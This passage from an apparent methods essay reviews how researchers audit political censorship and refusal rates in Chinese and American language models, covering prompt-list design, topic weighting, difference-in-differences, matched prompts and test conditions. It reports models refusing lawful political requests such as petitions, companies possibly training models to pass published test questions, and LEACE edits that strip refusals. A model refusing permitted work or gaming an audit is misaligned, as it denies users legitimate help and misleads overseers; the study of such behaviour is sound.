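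The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. This is weaker evidence because it depends on the models compared. ChatGLM's remaining answers averaged 447 characters, longer than GPT-4's, which averaged fewer than 400. Much of the difference between the groups comes from GPT-4o, whose answers averaged nearly 1,000 characters.

To test whether training text could explain the refusals, Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu reason that the language of the question should matter more if Chinese-language text were the whole cause. This result is some evidence against that explanation, although a model can apply what it learned from Chinese text when it answers in English. The paired questions also differ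 in tone. For example, one asks about the "June Fourth incident" in Chinese and the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. If the blunter English wording led to more refusals, the gap between languages would look smaller than it is.

Pan and Xu also marked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, because the Chinese government allows discussion of the subject or publicises its own account of it. They selected the questions themselves, then checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each subject. The Chinese and American models differed much less on these 30 questions. This is the paper's best evidence of a specifically political restriction, because general caution, weaker technology or a different market would probably have produced a similar gap on every subject.

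The comparison would be stronger if the 30 less sensitive questions resembled the other 115. Twelve of the 30 are about leaders and policies, compared with 5 of the others, and none is about ethnic minorities or democratic movements. The less sensitive subjects also tend to be more famous. Far more people have written about Mao Zedong than about a protest in a village near Xiamen in 2013, and a model that answered "I do not know" about the village would have counted as refusing. But the American models were asked about the same village and almost never refused, so obscurity can't explain most of the gap. Some of the sorting is also debatable, since the list marks the Great Chinese Famine as less sensitive but not the Great Leap Forward, which largely caused it.

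Pan and Xu compared the 30 questions with all 145, which include the 30. This overlap makes the contrast look smaller than it is. For example, if DeepSeek had refused none of the 30, it would have refused 46% of the other 115.

Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and does not show that regulation produced the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused much less than the other three, but they note that its academic origins could also explain this. They did not vary the wording, so they can't say whether a model would answer differently if Ai Weiwei were described as an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist. Because they used APIs, they missed restrictions that apply to whole conversations or accounts. In a manual test, for example, Ernie Bot erased a conversation after a forbidden prompt. They also advise later researchers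 to update the list, which they wrote in June 2023. Even then, it lacked the November 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns.

### Taking a list to another country

Pan and Xu's list is a good test of whether Chinese models withhold what the Chinese government suppresses, but it can't show which country's models are the most restricted. It contains hardly anything an American company would have reason to avoid, and GPT-4o answered almost everything on it. Dai and colleagues repeated their own test every two weeks and found two changes that Pan and Xu's list could not have detected: GPT-4.1 refused much more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse text about medication abortion the next month.

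Dai and colleagues had the opposite problem. They took 401 of their 421 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. If every topic counted equally, a model that refused only the 20 Chinese topics would have a refusal rate of 4.8%, which would look harmless. They avoid this by publishing separate rates for 52 categories, one of which holds the Chinese topics.

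In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt a Chinese list of prompts to other countries. Their dataset, PSP (Politically Sensitive Prompts), has two halves of 1,800 prompts each. For the first half, they started with about 1,330 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, which a user had posted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. A DeepSeek model extracted each prompt's theme and wrote counterparts set in other countries. The paper mentions five variations but names six countries (the United States, France, China, Russia, Italy and Israel), perhaps because the Chinese original counts as one of the six. For the second half, they used tweets removed in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, which the DeepSeek model turned into explicit requests. The seven models they tested refused between 20% and 63% of the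 combined set.

One prompt in the Chinese-derived half asks for a plan to help American protesters regroup if the police arrest their leaders. Chinese censors work especially hard to suppress organised protest, but it is legal and ordinary in American politics. A model that declines may simply be cautious about unrest. The prompt tests how a model handles a Chinese taboo in an American setting, but it can't show which subjects are sensitive in the United States. A prompt list drawn from Italian records might include few protests and many libel cases brought by politicians.

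The tweets are closer to local evidence, but X removed some of them for breaking its own rules rather than at a government's request. The two halves of PSP also cover different countries, with only France and Russia in both. Using PSP to compare Turkey with China would mean comparing rewritten tweets with adapted Hugging Face prompts, and that difference in source could affect how often models refuse.

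A question reused across countries can even measure censorship about the wrong country. CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked about political opposition in other countries, the model Kimi K2.5 replaced much or all of its answer with material about China 69% of the time. An auditor who recorded such answers as evasions about Kenya or Estonia would mistake the Chinese government's sensitivity to the word "opposition" for sensitivity about those countries.

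CEIAS concludes that the topic rather than the country triggers this behaviour. But it did not ask about China, so it could not show whether China receives stricter treatment. China probably does. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the place in otherwise identical requests and found that Chinese models refused substantially more often when the place was China.

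### Identical templates and local topics

Comparisons between countries need measurement equivalence just as comparisons between languages do. For a pair of prompts about countries A and B, it can be written as:

P(refusal of prompt A | θ) = P(refusal of prompt B | θ)

Here θ is how strongly the model restricts political content about a country. If a model restricts content about two countries equally, it should be equally likely to refuse equivalent prompts about each. Nobody can observe θ directly, so an auditor has to argue that the prompts are equivalent based on how they were made and on the pattern of answers.

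One approach is to write a template and change only the country or leader, as the Oversight Board and CEIAS did. This rules out differences in wording and limits the auditor's freedom to pick harder questions for one country. Another is to choose topics that play the same role in each country. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, did something like this, drawing sensitive statements from 12 countries in categories that included politics, religion and hate speech, and translating them for a test of 15 models with 1,118 queries. Local topics are more likely to touch on what a government suppresses, but they differ between countries in wording, detail and danger.

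A template that asks a model to satirise the king works for Thailand and Britain, but not for Turkey or the United States, which have no king. Replacing "king" with "head of state" makes the template usable everywhere, but the auditor is then comparing Charles III, whose role is largely ceremonial, with Xi Jinping, who governs. The Oversight Board faced a similar problem when it needed a governing institution or ruling party in each country. It used the House of Lords for Britain, which British politicians regularly propose abolishing, and the Communist Party for China. A model that attacks one but not the other may be responding to how much power each has. With local topics, an auditor could choose whoever is best protected in each country, perhaps the king in Thailand and the president in Turkey, but Britain has no comparable figure.

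Separatism is hard to compare with either approach. A template that asks for the case for a region's independence could name Scotland, which held a legal referendum in 2014; Tibet, where advocating independence is a crime; or Texas, where the idea is legal but marginal. These requests differ politically even though they share the same wording. An auditor who instead chose the most heavily suppressed movement in each country might pick Kurdish independence for Turkey. But the United States and the European Union have listed the PKK, the best-known Kurdish armed group, as a terrorist organisation, so a model's refusal could come from a rule about terrorism.

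A template can also imply a claim that one government disputes. CEIAS asked about the national cuisine of Taiwan, and Alibaba's Qwen began its answer by declaring Taiwan an inalienable part of China. The same question about Mexico implies no disputed claim. Overall, 81% of the Chinese models' answers about Taiwan contained substantial official messaging, and CEIAS reported these answers separately to avoid distorting the other results.

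In wartime, governments restrict different kinds of speech. In March 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its armed forces, which in practice covers many reports of civilian deaths. That same month, Ukraine made it a crime to publish the location of its troops without permission. Both subjects would belong on a list of wartime speech that each country restricts. But a question about civilians killed in Bucha can be answered with documented facts, while answering one about Ukrainian air defences could help someone bomb them. A model that answers the first and refuses the second isn't necessarily favouring Ukraine. A template about "your country's war" would avoid that mismatch but wouldn't work for Chile or Japan, which aren't at war.

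Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and France but legal in the United States. A prompt list built from material withheld in Germany is therefore likely to include it, and a model that refuses to write it will appear to censor German politics. *The Safety Divide*, a report by the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tests models with similar requests but treats refusal as the correct response, so the same refusal would count in a model's favour there.

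Using the same template for every country does not guarantee comparable prompts either. Suppose an auditor asks models to argue that a historical atrocity never happened. German law forbids that argument about the Holocaust. Turkey's government says the mass killing of Armenians in 1915 was not genocide, and Turkish prosecutors have charged writers who challenged the official account. The auditor would therefore be requesting illegal speech for Germany and something close to the official position for Turkey. These prompts can still be informative, but an auditor should report them separately and leave them out of the main refusal rate.

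A cross-national audit is safer if it uses both a common set of templates and a local set of prompts for each country, and reports the results separately, because the two approaches fail in different ways. If a model refuses more prompts about Thailand than about Britain on both sets, neither weakness alone is likely to explain the gap. If the gap appears only on the local set, the model may be restricting particular events and names that the templates never mention, or the Thai prompts may be more dangerous or more loaded than the British ones. Someone has to read the prompts to judge which explanation is more likely.

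### How the mix of topics changes the rate

Even when each prompt has a good counterpart, two lists can give different results because they contain different proportions of each topic. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of prompts about protests and 10% of prompts about history, whichever country they concern. If protests make up a share w of the list, the refusal rate in per cent is:

80w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 70w

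| Mix of prompts | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% protest, 30% history | 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 | 59% |
| 30% protest, 70% history | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 10 | 31% |
| Equal weight for each topic | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 | 45% |

If the list about China had the first mix and the list about Thailand had the second, the model would appear to refuse prompts about China nearly twice as often, even though it treats the two countries identically. Calculating a refusal rate for each topic and then averaging the two rates gives 45% for both countries.

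Real lists are often this uneven. Of Pan and Xu's 145 questions, 36 concern sovereignty (mostly Taiwan and Hong Kong), 23 ethnic issues, 22 freedom of expression, 17 leaders and policies, 16 protest and association, 12 democratic movements, 12 religion and 7 historical events. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements and very rarely on leaders, policies and history. More questions about dissidents would have raised its 60% refusal rate, and more about presidents would have lowered it.

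When some topics have few questions, weighting topics equally gives each of those questions a large influence on the overall rate. If Pan and Xu had weighted their eight topics equally, each question about history would have counted about five times as much as a question about sovereignty. A single badly worded history question could have moved the overall rate by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 in the unweighted list. It is better to plan for equal numbers of prompts per topic from the start. Equal weights are also a judgement, since history may not matter as much as protest. Publishing the rate for each topic lets readers who disagree apply their own weights.

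### Building the lists

An auditor comparing, say, China, Thailand, Turkey and Britain should begin with the same kinds of records for each country, such as takedown requests, court cases and human-rights reports. These records will be uneven. China blocks X, so there is no collection of tweets withheld in China to compare with the Turkish one. A government that publishes its court orders also leaves more records than one whose officials telephone editors. Using at least two sources per country and limiting the number of prompts from each reduces the effect of these gaps.

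Before collecting prompts, the auditor sets quotas, such as 50 each on criticism of leaders, protest, territorial disputes, minority rights and past abuses by the state. If a model refuses half the prompts on a topic, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 50 prompts and 11 with 20. Repeating each prompt more times won't reduce this error much, because it comes from which prompts are on the list. When a country has no real equivalent for a topic, the auditor should leave the topic out of comparisons with that country, because filling the quota with trivial prompts would artificially lower its refusal rate.

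Two or more people who know the country's politics and hold differing political views then review the prompts separately. They can judge whether a subject is sensitive there, whether an answer would be dangerous for reasons other than politics, and whether the wording takes a side. For example, one question in Pan and Xu's list uses a mocking name in English, the "50 Cent Party", for people paid to post pro-government comments, but the Chinese version uses the neutral term "internet commentators". Reviewers could also challenge decisions such as marking Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party as less sensitive than the Kuomintang, even though Beijing is far more hostile to the Democratic Progressive Party.

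A pilot on a few models shows which prompts are too easy or too hard to reveal differences. The Oversight Board's requests for violent content were too hard, because models refused nearly all of them, leaving almost no room for a gap between countries. At the other extreme, two companies' models comply more than 98% of the time on SpeechMap, a public project that asks models to write contentious political material. Its creator has asked whether the test is reaching its limit, but argues that its purpose is to track changes over time. An easy prompt is still useful for that, because a model that starts refusing it has changed.

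The auditor should not keep only the prompts that models refuse, since this would inflate every refusal rate. The pilot should also use different models from the main audit, so that the prompt list is not tuned to the models being tested.

The next step after the pilot is to check for prompts that behave oddly in one country, a problem that psychologists and educational testers call differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes such an item as one on which groups differ because of the item's own bias or ambiguity rather than the trait the test is meant to measure. The paper reports no known earlier systematic work on whether tests of language models measure the same thing across languages. They may not, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which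 translating a questionnaire item shifted models' scores by 5 to 20%.

The basic check compares each prompt with the others on the same topic and country. Suppose models refuse about 30% of protest prompts for both Thailand and Britain, but in one matched pair they refuse the version about Thailand 90% of the time and the version about Britain 25% of the time. Since the models treat the two countries alike on the other protest prompts, something specific to that Thailand prompt is probably responsible. It might name a banned organisation or mention suicide. Three of Pan and Xu's questions concern self-immolation, and a model could refuse them because of a rule about self-harm rather than because they involve Tibet or Falun Gong.

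An odd result is a reason to reread the prompt, but not to delete it automatically, because the model may really be restricting that one event. The check will also miss a problem shared by all of a country's prompts. If every Thai prompt is more provocative than its British counterpart, none will stand out from the other Thai prompts, so only reviewers can catch the problem. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* offers the complementary method of ranking all the items by their estimated properties in each language version and checking whether the order stays the same. An auditor could do this for countries by checking whether the prompts that models refuse most about Thailand are counterparts of those they refuse most about Britain.

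### Publishing prompts or keeping them private

Researchers have strong reasons to publish everything. Because Pan and Xu released all 145 questions, anyone can count the topics, question the choice of less sensitive subjects and compare the Chinese wording with the English. Dai and colleagues also published their dataset, and all of SpeechMap's data is public.

As CEIAS points out, the permitted questions in China's compliance tests are not public, so a model can stay under the 5% limit on refusals and still refuse many harmless questions that resemble sensitive ones.

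The main scientific argument for keeping prompts secret is contamination. Once prompts are online, they can enter the training text of later models, along with articles that quote earlier refusals or give the correct answers. A company can also train its model to answer the published questions while leaving its other restrictions in place. Contamination probably did not affect Pan and Xu's results, because they submitted the paper in February 2025, before the list was published, but it is a growing problem for anyone who uses the list now.

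The risk to people is harder to deal with. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) studied how Qwen's internal workings affect its treatment of subjects such as protest and surveillance, but withheld their political prompts. They did not want to circulate prompts designed to elicit sensitive material, or to have the results quoted out of context. Their most persuasive reason is that publication could endanger collaborators with ties to the countries concerned. A Thai reviewer who helps write prompts criticising the king could face prosecution, and removing the reviewer's name may not help when only a few people have the expertise.

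The main political measurements in Wu and Che's study use 20 prompts, each run 50 times. Wu and Che will consider requests for access from researchers with a documented reason, but most readers have no way to judge whether the prompts are fair.

For most audits, a reasonable compromise is to publish half of the prompts, chosen at random within each country and topic, and keep the rest private. The auditor can publish the sources and topic counts for both halves and let an independent researcher inspect the private half. Prompts that could identify or incriminate a collaborator should stay private permanently. The auditor can release the other private prompts when a new set replaces them.

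The split also provides a test for contamination. If a model refuses 30% of both halves one year, then 10% of the public half and 30% of the private half the next, the drop more likely means that the model learned the published questions than that the company relaxed its restrictions in general. But the private half won't stay secret forever, because an auditor who tests a model through its maker's API sends the company every prompt. Auditors therefore need to replace private prompts regularly, keeping enough old ones in each round to show whether a change in the refusal rate comes from the model or from the new questions.

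## Matched prompts, control questions and test conditions

Even a well-built list of prompts can yield a misleading refusal rate. One of two tests by Liu and colleagues asked for help with abuses of power, such as rigging an election, which a company might reasonably train its model to refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 88% of these requests and DeepSeek refused 79%, but Claude's higher rate doesn't necessarily make it the more politically restricted model. The other test asked for help with lawful activities such as petitions. DeepSeek refused 90% of those requests when they concerned China, while the four American models, including Claude, averaged 23%.

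Suppose a model's refusal rate on political prompts is the sum of its general caution, c, and an extra political restriction, p. A rate of 40% could mean that c is 40 and p is 0, or that c is 5 and p is 35, and sending more political prompts won't show which. The auditor can find c from the refusal rate on control questions, for which p should be zero, and subtract it from the political refusal rate to get p.

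### Comparing two gaps

Difference-in-differences, a method that economists use to evaluate policies, applies this subtraction to two groups of models. It takes the gap between the groups' refusal rates on political prompts and subtracts their gap on non-political prompts of equal severity:

DiD = (P₁ − P₂) − (N₁ − N₂)

P is the refusal rate on political prompts, N is the refusal rate on non-political ones, and the subscripts stand for the two groups. If the first group is just more cautious overall, it should refuse more prompts of both kinds, and the two gaps should cancel out.

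Liu and colleagues used this method to compare four Chinese models with four American ones. They took 58 political requests from a larger set about authoritarian abuses, including military coups, mass surveillance and ethnic persecution. For controls, they took 58 harmful but non-political requests from AdvBench, a public collection that covers subjects such as hacking and harassment. The two sets had similar overall scores on a measure of harmfulness, although the individual prompts did not correspond. The models refused the following shares in English:

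| Model | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 87.9% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 20.7% | 84.2% |
| **American models** | **64.7%** | **94.3%** |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 96.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 79.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 87.9% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.4% | 100% |
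| **Chinese models** | **88.8%** | **100%** |

The result is (88.8 − 64.7) − (100 − 94.3), or 18.4 percentage points. Taken at face value, this difference means the Chinese models are especially restrictive about politics.

The researchers used a randomisation test to check whether chance could explain this difference. If a model's origin had no effect, any four of the eight models could equally well have been labelled "Chinese". Of the 70 ways to choose four models from eight, 17 gave a difference at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243), so a difference this large would not be unusual by chance. More prompts would not have helped much, because origin varies only between models and there were only eight.

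The test appears to count differences in both directions. Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of the result but not its size, so the lowest possible p-value with four models in each group is 2/70, or 0.029. With three in each group, it would be 2/20, or 0.1, so even perfectly separated groups would not meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

The result also depends heavily on which models are compared. It falls to 16.8 points without GPT-4o and to −0.9 without GPT-4o and Gemini. It is 13.1 points if the fifth Chinese model is Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that Liu and colleagues had kept separate. Based on the published rates, removing Gemini alone would leave about 7 points. Much of the apparent Chinese effect therefore comes from Gemini, which complies unusually often with authoritarian requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that this test gives only limited support to the idea that Chinese models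 have a distinctive pattern of political refusal.

The controls were also too easy to refuse. The Chinese models refused all of them and the American models refused 94.3%, so the gap could not have been larger than the 5.7 points observed. If the Chinese models are much more cautious in general, these controls could not measure the full difference, and the formula would wrongly count the unmeasured caution as political. Controls that models refuse about half the time would be more informative.

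Although the prompts were equally harmful, the American models refused the controls far more often than the political requests, perhaps because companies have had years to train their models on AdvBench and similar lists. An auditor could instead choose controls by how often other models refuse them in a pilot.

A larger and more certain result would still have been weak evidence of censorship, because refusing to help plan a coup isn't suppressing dissent.

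### Changing one feature at a time

The second test by Liu and colleagues avoids most of these problems by comparing each model with itself. They wrote requests on 18 policy topics and varied three features in every combination. The request referred to China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The user wanted either to organise other people, for instance in a petition or strike, or to research and write something alone. The user also either supported or opposed the government's policy. This makes 18 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 216 prompts, all lawful and non-violent.

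For a minimum-wage policy, the prompts named Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the invented Riverton and Oakvale. Only the cities and the word for the government changed between these versions. The researchers sent each prompt once to each of the eight models and to two small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The rates of open refusal in English were:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place | Organising others | Acting alone |
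|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Across the four Chinese models, changing the setting from a foreign democracy to China raised the refusal rate by 62 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. General caution can't explain this, because the same models received otherwise identical requests. The gap ranged from 38 points for Doubao to 79 for DeepSeek. Doubao refused 61% of requests even when they were about foreign democracies. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in open refusals was smaller, partly because the models evaded requests more often.

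The fictional places tested whether models respond to China in particular or to any change of place name. The Chinese models' refusal rates for fictional and foreign places differed by only 4.5 points, and a statistical test indicated that the true difference was smaller than 10 points. But several of the fictional names, including Springfield, Georgetown and Kingsport, belong to real American towns. A model could easily have taken these prompts to be about the United States, which would make the fictional setting a second foreign democracy. An invented country with an authoritarian government would have been a more useful control.

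Organising others raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27 points, compared with 15 for opposing the government. Even when the user supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6% for acting alone to 53.7% for organising others. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese social media censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. Organising others raised refusals in only three of the four models, by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, while DeepSeek's refusal rate fell by 2 points.

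Some models may refuse to help organise anything, political or not. To check, Liu and colleagues added 12 placebo prompts with the same form but no political content, such as a request for help with a library's charity book drive. Asking for help with organising raised the Chinese models' refusals of these prompts by 8 points. Subtracting this from the 27-point increase for political prompts leaves about 19 points that seem specific to politics.

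That estimate is uncertain because there were few placebos. The published coefficients imply that the four models together refused three of 24 requests to organise an apolitical event and one of 24 requests to act alone, so the 8-point difference comes from two answers. The 19-point result has a p-value of 0.037 if the calculation allows for variation between topics, but 0.26 if it allows for variation between models. A later audit should include about as many placebos as political prompts.

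The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that opposed the government but involved no organising. They might have mistaken an opinion piece for a call to action, so the researchers gave them the same prompts in Chinese and asked only whether each one involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the political requests that involved no organising, so such mistakes probably don't explain most of their refusals. Doubao refused to label 61 of the 72 prompts about political organising in China, though it labelled nearly all the other prompts.

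The American models also refused more often when asked about China, by 23 points. Whatever caused this may also explain part of the Chinese models' 62-point gap. Subtracting 23 from 62 leaves 39 points, another difference-in-differences.

One possible reason for refusing to help with organising is concern that the user could be arrested. Among the American models, organising raised refusals by about 22 points when the user opposed the government and 7 when the user supported it, which is roughly the pattern this concern would produce. Among the Chinese models, the increases were about 24 points for opponents and 30 for supporters, so this concern doesn't explain their pattern well.

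### What changes along with the country

Replacing Lyon with Guangzhou changes the likely consequences for the user. The foreign settings in this experiment were all democracies, so the comparison can't show whether the models treat China differently from other authoritarian countries. Adding Vietnam, Egypt and Belarus would help. If Chinese models refused requests about those countries as rarely as requests about France, danger to the user would be a poor explanation for the higher refusal rate for requests about China. The auditor could also vary where the user claims to live, since someone writing from Toronto usually faces less risk than someone writing from Wuhan.

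A leader's fame can affect refusals in either direction. A model may refuse to mock an obscure prime minister because it has too little information about them, or a famous president because its maker added rules after public complaints. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by naming cities and governments instead of leaders, but protest flyers and satirical poems usually need a named target. Asking for a flattering poem about each leader is a useful control. If a model will praise Xi Jinping but not mock him, neither a lack of information nor a ban on poems about politicians can explain the refusal.

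The amount and content of training text also differ between countries. English-language reports of protests in China often mention arrests, so a model could learn to associate the two without any instruction from its maker. Auditors can use placebos set in the same cities to check whether the model handles ordinary requests about them normally. Censorship reduces the amount of text about a country, so statistically adjusting the scores for that amount could remove part of the effect that the auditor wants to measure.

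Yadav and colleagues tested seven models, five of them from American or French developers. The models complied most often with prompts about the United States and France and least often with prompts about China and Russia. Political restriction, danger to the user and differences in training text could each produce this ranking. They also conclude that refusals do not differ across countries, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking.

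### Removing the politics from a prompt

An auditor can avoid changing the country by trying to remove the political content instead. Yadav and colleagues did this with their PSP prompts. GPT-4o extracted the topics of each prompt, and the researchers inserted them into a harmless question asking whether the model could answer questions about those topics. The refusal rates fell for every model:

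| Model | Original prompt | Topic only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

The paper interprets this test in two incompatible ways. Its introduction treats a fall in refusals as a sign of political censorship, while its scoring method counts the refusals that remain as censorship. Nearly all of Llama 3.3 70B's refusals disappeared, so it looks heavily censored by the first standard but is the least censored of the seven models by the second.

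The second interpretation is more convincing because the rewritten prompt still names the political topic but removes the request, which may have been for something dangerous. A fall in refusals therefore suggests that the model was refusing the task, while a model that still won't discuss the topic is restricted on the subject itself.

DeepSeek made a distilled model by training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own R1 model. The distilled model refused to discuss 11.8% of topics, compared with 0.9% for the original Llama model. This suggests that political restrictions can pass from one model to another through this kind of training.

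The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is much less reliable. Yadav and colleagues classed 87% of its answers to the topic-only prompts as irrelevant or nonsensical and excluded them from the calculation. Only 3.5% of all its answers were refusals, yet the paper names it as one of the models that actively apply censorship.

The researchers also left the prompts unchanged and used LEACE, a mathematical procedure that alters a model's internal representation of a text so that a simple linear test can no longer detect whether the text is political. They fitted it on 150 political prompts and 150 prompts about non-political taboos. The refusal rate then fell from 63.1% to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0% to 9.4% for OLMo.

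This method comes closer to changing only the politics, but it may also damage the model. LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter built on a language model, stopped producing usable output after the same treatment. An auditor should therefore erase an unrelated concept in the same way and check that refusals don't fall by a similar amount. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outside auditors can't use it on most commercial models.

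### Conditions to fix or vary

Matched prompts are comparable only if the models receive them under the same conditions. A setting that affects one model more than the others, or political prompts more than controls, can create a false difference or hide a real one. If a setting raises every refusal rate by the same amount, its effect cancels out when the auditor subtracts one gap from another.

**Model version and date.** Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. So if Chinese models refuse more than American ones, comparing a new Chinese model with an old American one would understate the gap.

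Testing smaller versions of a model can also give misleading results. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports far less open refusal by the full DeepSeek-R1 than an earlier study found in Qwen models trained to imitate it, and suggests that the different versions are a likely reason. An auditor who tests the smaller models to save money could overstate DeepSeek's restrictions. It is best to record each model's exact identifier and test all the models within the same few days. To study change over time, the auditor can repeat the same prompts on different dates.

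**App or API.** Apps often add restrictions, so testing one company's app against another's API tends to make the first company look stricter. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*, for example, found that the election safeguards on Gemini's website in 2024 were missing from its API.

More recent evidence on refusals is weaker than its presentation suggests. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the web and the API, and concluded that the web versions were consistently more restrictive. Human reviewers found Gemini's web answer more restricted in six cases and its API answer in four. For ChatGPT, they found the web answer more restricted in three cases and the API answer in one. Two models also judged the answers. GPT-4o counted 18 against 9 for Gemini and 18 against 13 for ChatGPT, while Claude found much larger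 gaps. If the route made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 13 almost half the time. A classifier the researchers trained to detect restricted answers flagged 86% of ChatGPT's web answers and 26% of its API answers, but for Gemini it flagged more through the API (89%) than on the web (78%). The researchers also acknowledge that they had no harmless control prompts.

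Studies of other behaviour show that whether a model scores higher through the API or on the web can vary by model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), three of four models flattered users more on the web, but DeepSeek's rate on one measure fell from 82.3% through the API to 43.0% on the web.

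Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison of APIs and chatbot apps in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, although they mainly measured accuracy and bias rather than political refusals. They used fresh browser sessions, turned off memory, disabled web search where possible and sent each prompt to the API and the app within seconds of each other. The API rankings of the seven systems still matched their app rankings only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.52. Adding published copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests barely reduced the gap in accuracy, and changing the temperature made no significant difference. An auditor who wants to describe what app users experience therefore has to test the app.

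**Added safety filters.** A filter outside the model adds refusals, so it biases the comparison against any service that has it switched on. Alibaba's service sometimes blocks a request and returns an error message that data inspection failed. Liu and colleagues counted these errors as refusals. Discarding them as technical faults would make Qwen look more open than it is.

Auditors can avoid a service's filters by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but this doesn't always produce freer answers. In their twelve-country study, Lipphardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 gave evasive or heavily qualified answers 15% more often (in relative terms) when they ran it themselves than when they used the company's API.

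**System prompt.** Giving every model the same system prompt can still bias a comparison, because some models follow system prompts more closely than others. An instruction to obey the user, for example, would make those models look more open. The position of the instruction matters too. *Dual Standards* put the same short instructions in the system prompt when using the API but in the user's message on the web, so its comparison changed both the interface and the position of the instructions. Running the audit once without a system prompt and once with a neutral one would show whether the ranking of models depends on the system prompt.

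**User location.** A company may apply stricter rules in some countries, so testing from only one place can make its model look more open or more restricted than it is elsewhere. Lipphardt and colleagues sent prompts through VPNs, which make a request appear to come from another country. Gemini 2.5 Flash restricted its answers about German politics 74% more often, in relative terms, for requests from India than from Brazil. This was one of very many comparisons, and the researchers sent each prompt only once from each place, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

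Some models are also unavailable in certain countries, which can distort averages. Lipphardt and colleagues report the most restriction for requests from Russia. OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there, so the only commercial services they could test were DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate of restricted answers in the study and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the lowest, so the mix of models may explain much of Russia's result. Comparisons between locations should include only models that are available in all of them.

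**Temperature.** At a temperature near zero, a model tends to either always or never refuse a given prompt. If one model refuses a prompt 40% of the time at temperature 1 and another refuses it 60% of the time, lowering the temperature to near zero could widen the gap from 20 points to 100. If the rates are 60% and 90%, the gap could disappear.

Auditors can't always set the same temperature for every model. Liu and colleagues left temperature out of their requests to Doubao and Kimi because their APIs reject or ignore the setting. It is then better to use the default for every model, and report doing so, than to set some models to zero and leave others at an unknown value.

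**Repeated runs.** In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, five times at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the prompts received answers in more than one category (refusal, partial help or full help), depending on the model. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% still did, partly because of tiny differences in how the chips do arithmetic and partly because the model classifying the answers was inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature 1 matched the most common answer 90% of the time, and using three answers raised this to about 95%.

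If the score is an average refusal rate, too few runs make it noisier but don't push it in either direction. But a score that counts whether a model *ever* refused a prompt rises with the number of runs. A model that refuses a prompt 20% of the time has a 20% chance of being counted as refusing after one run and a 67% chance after five. Auditors who use this kind of score need the same number of runs for every model, and they can't compare their results with those of an audit that used a different number.

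## Comparing answers across languages

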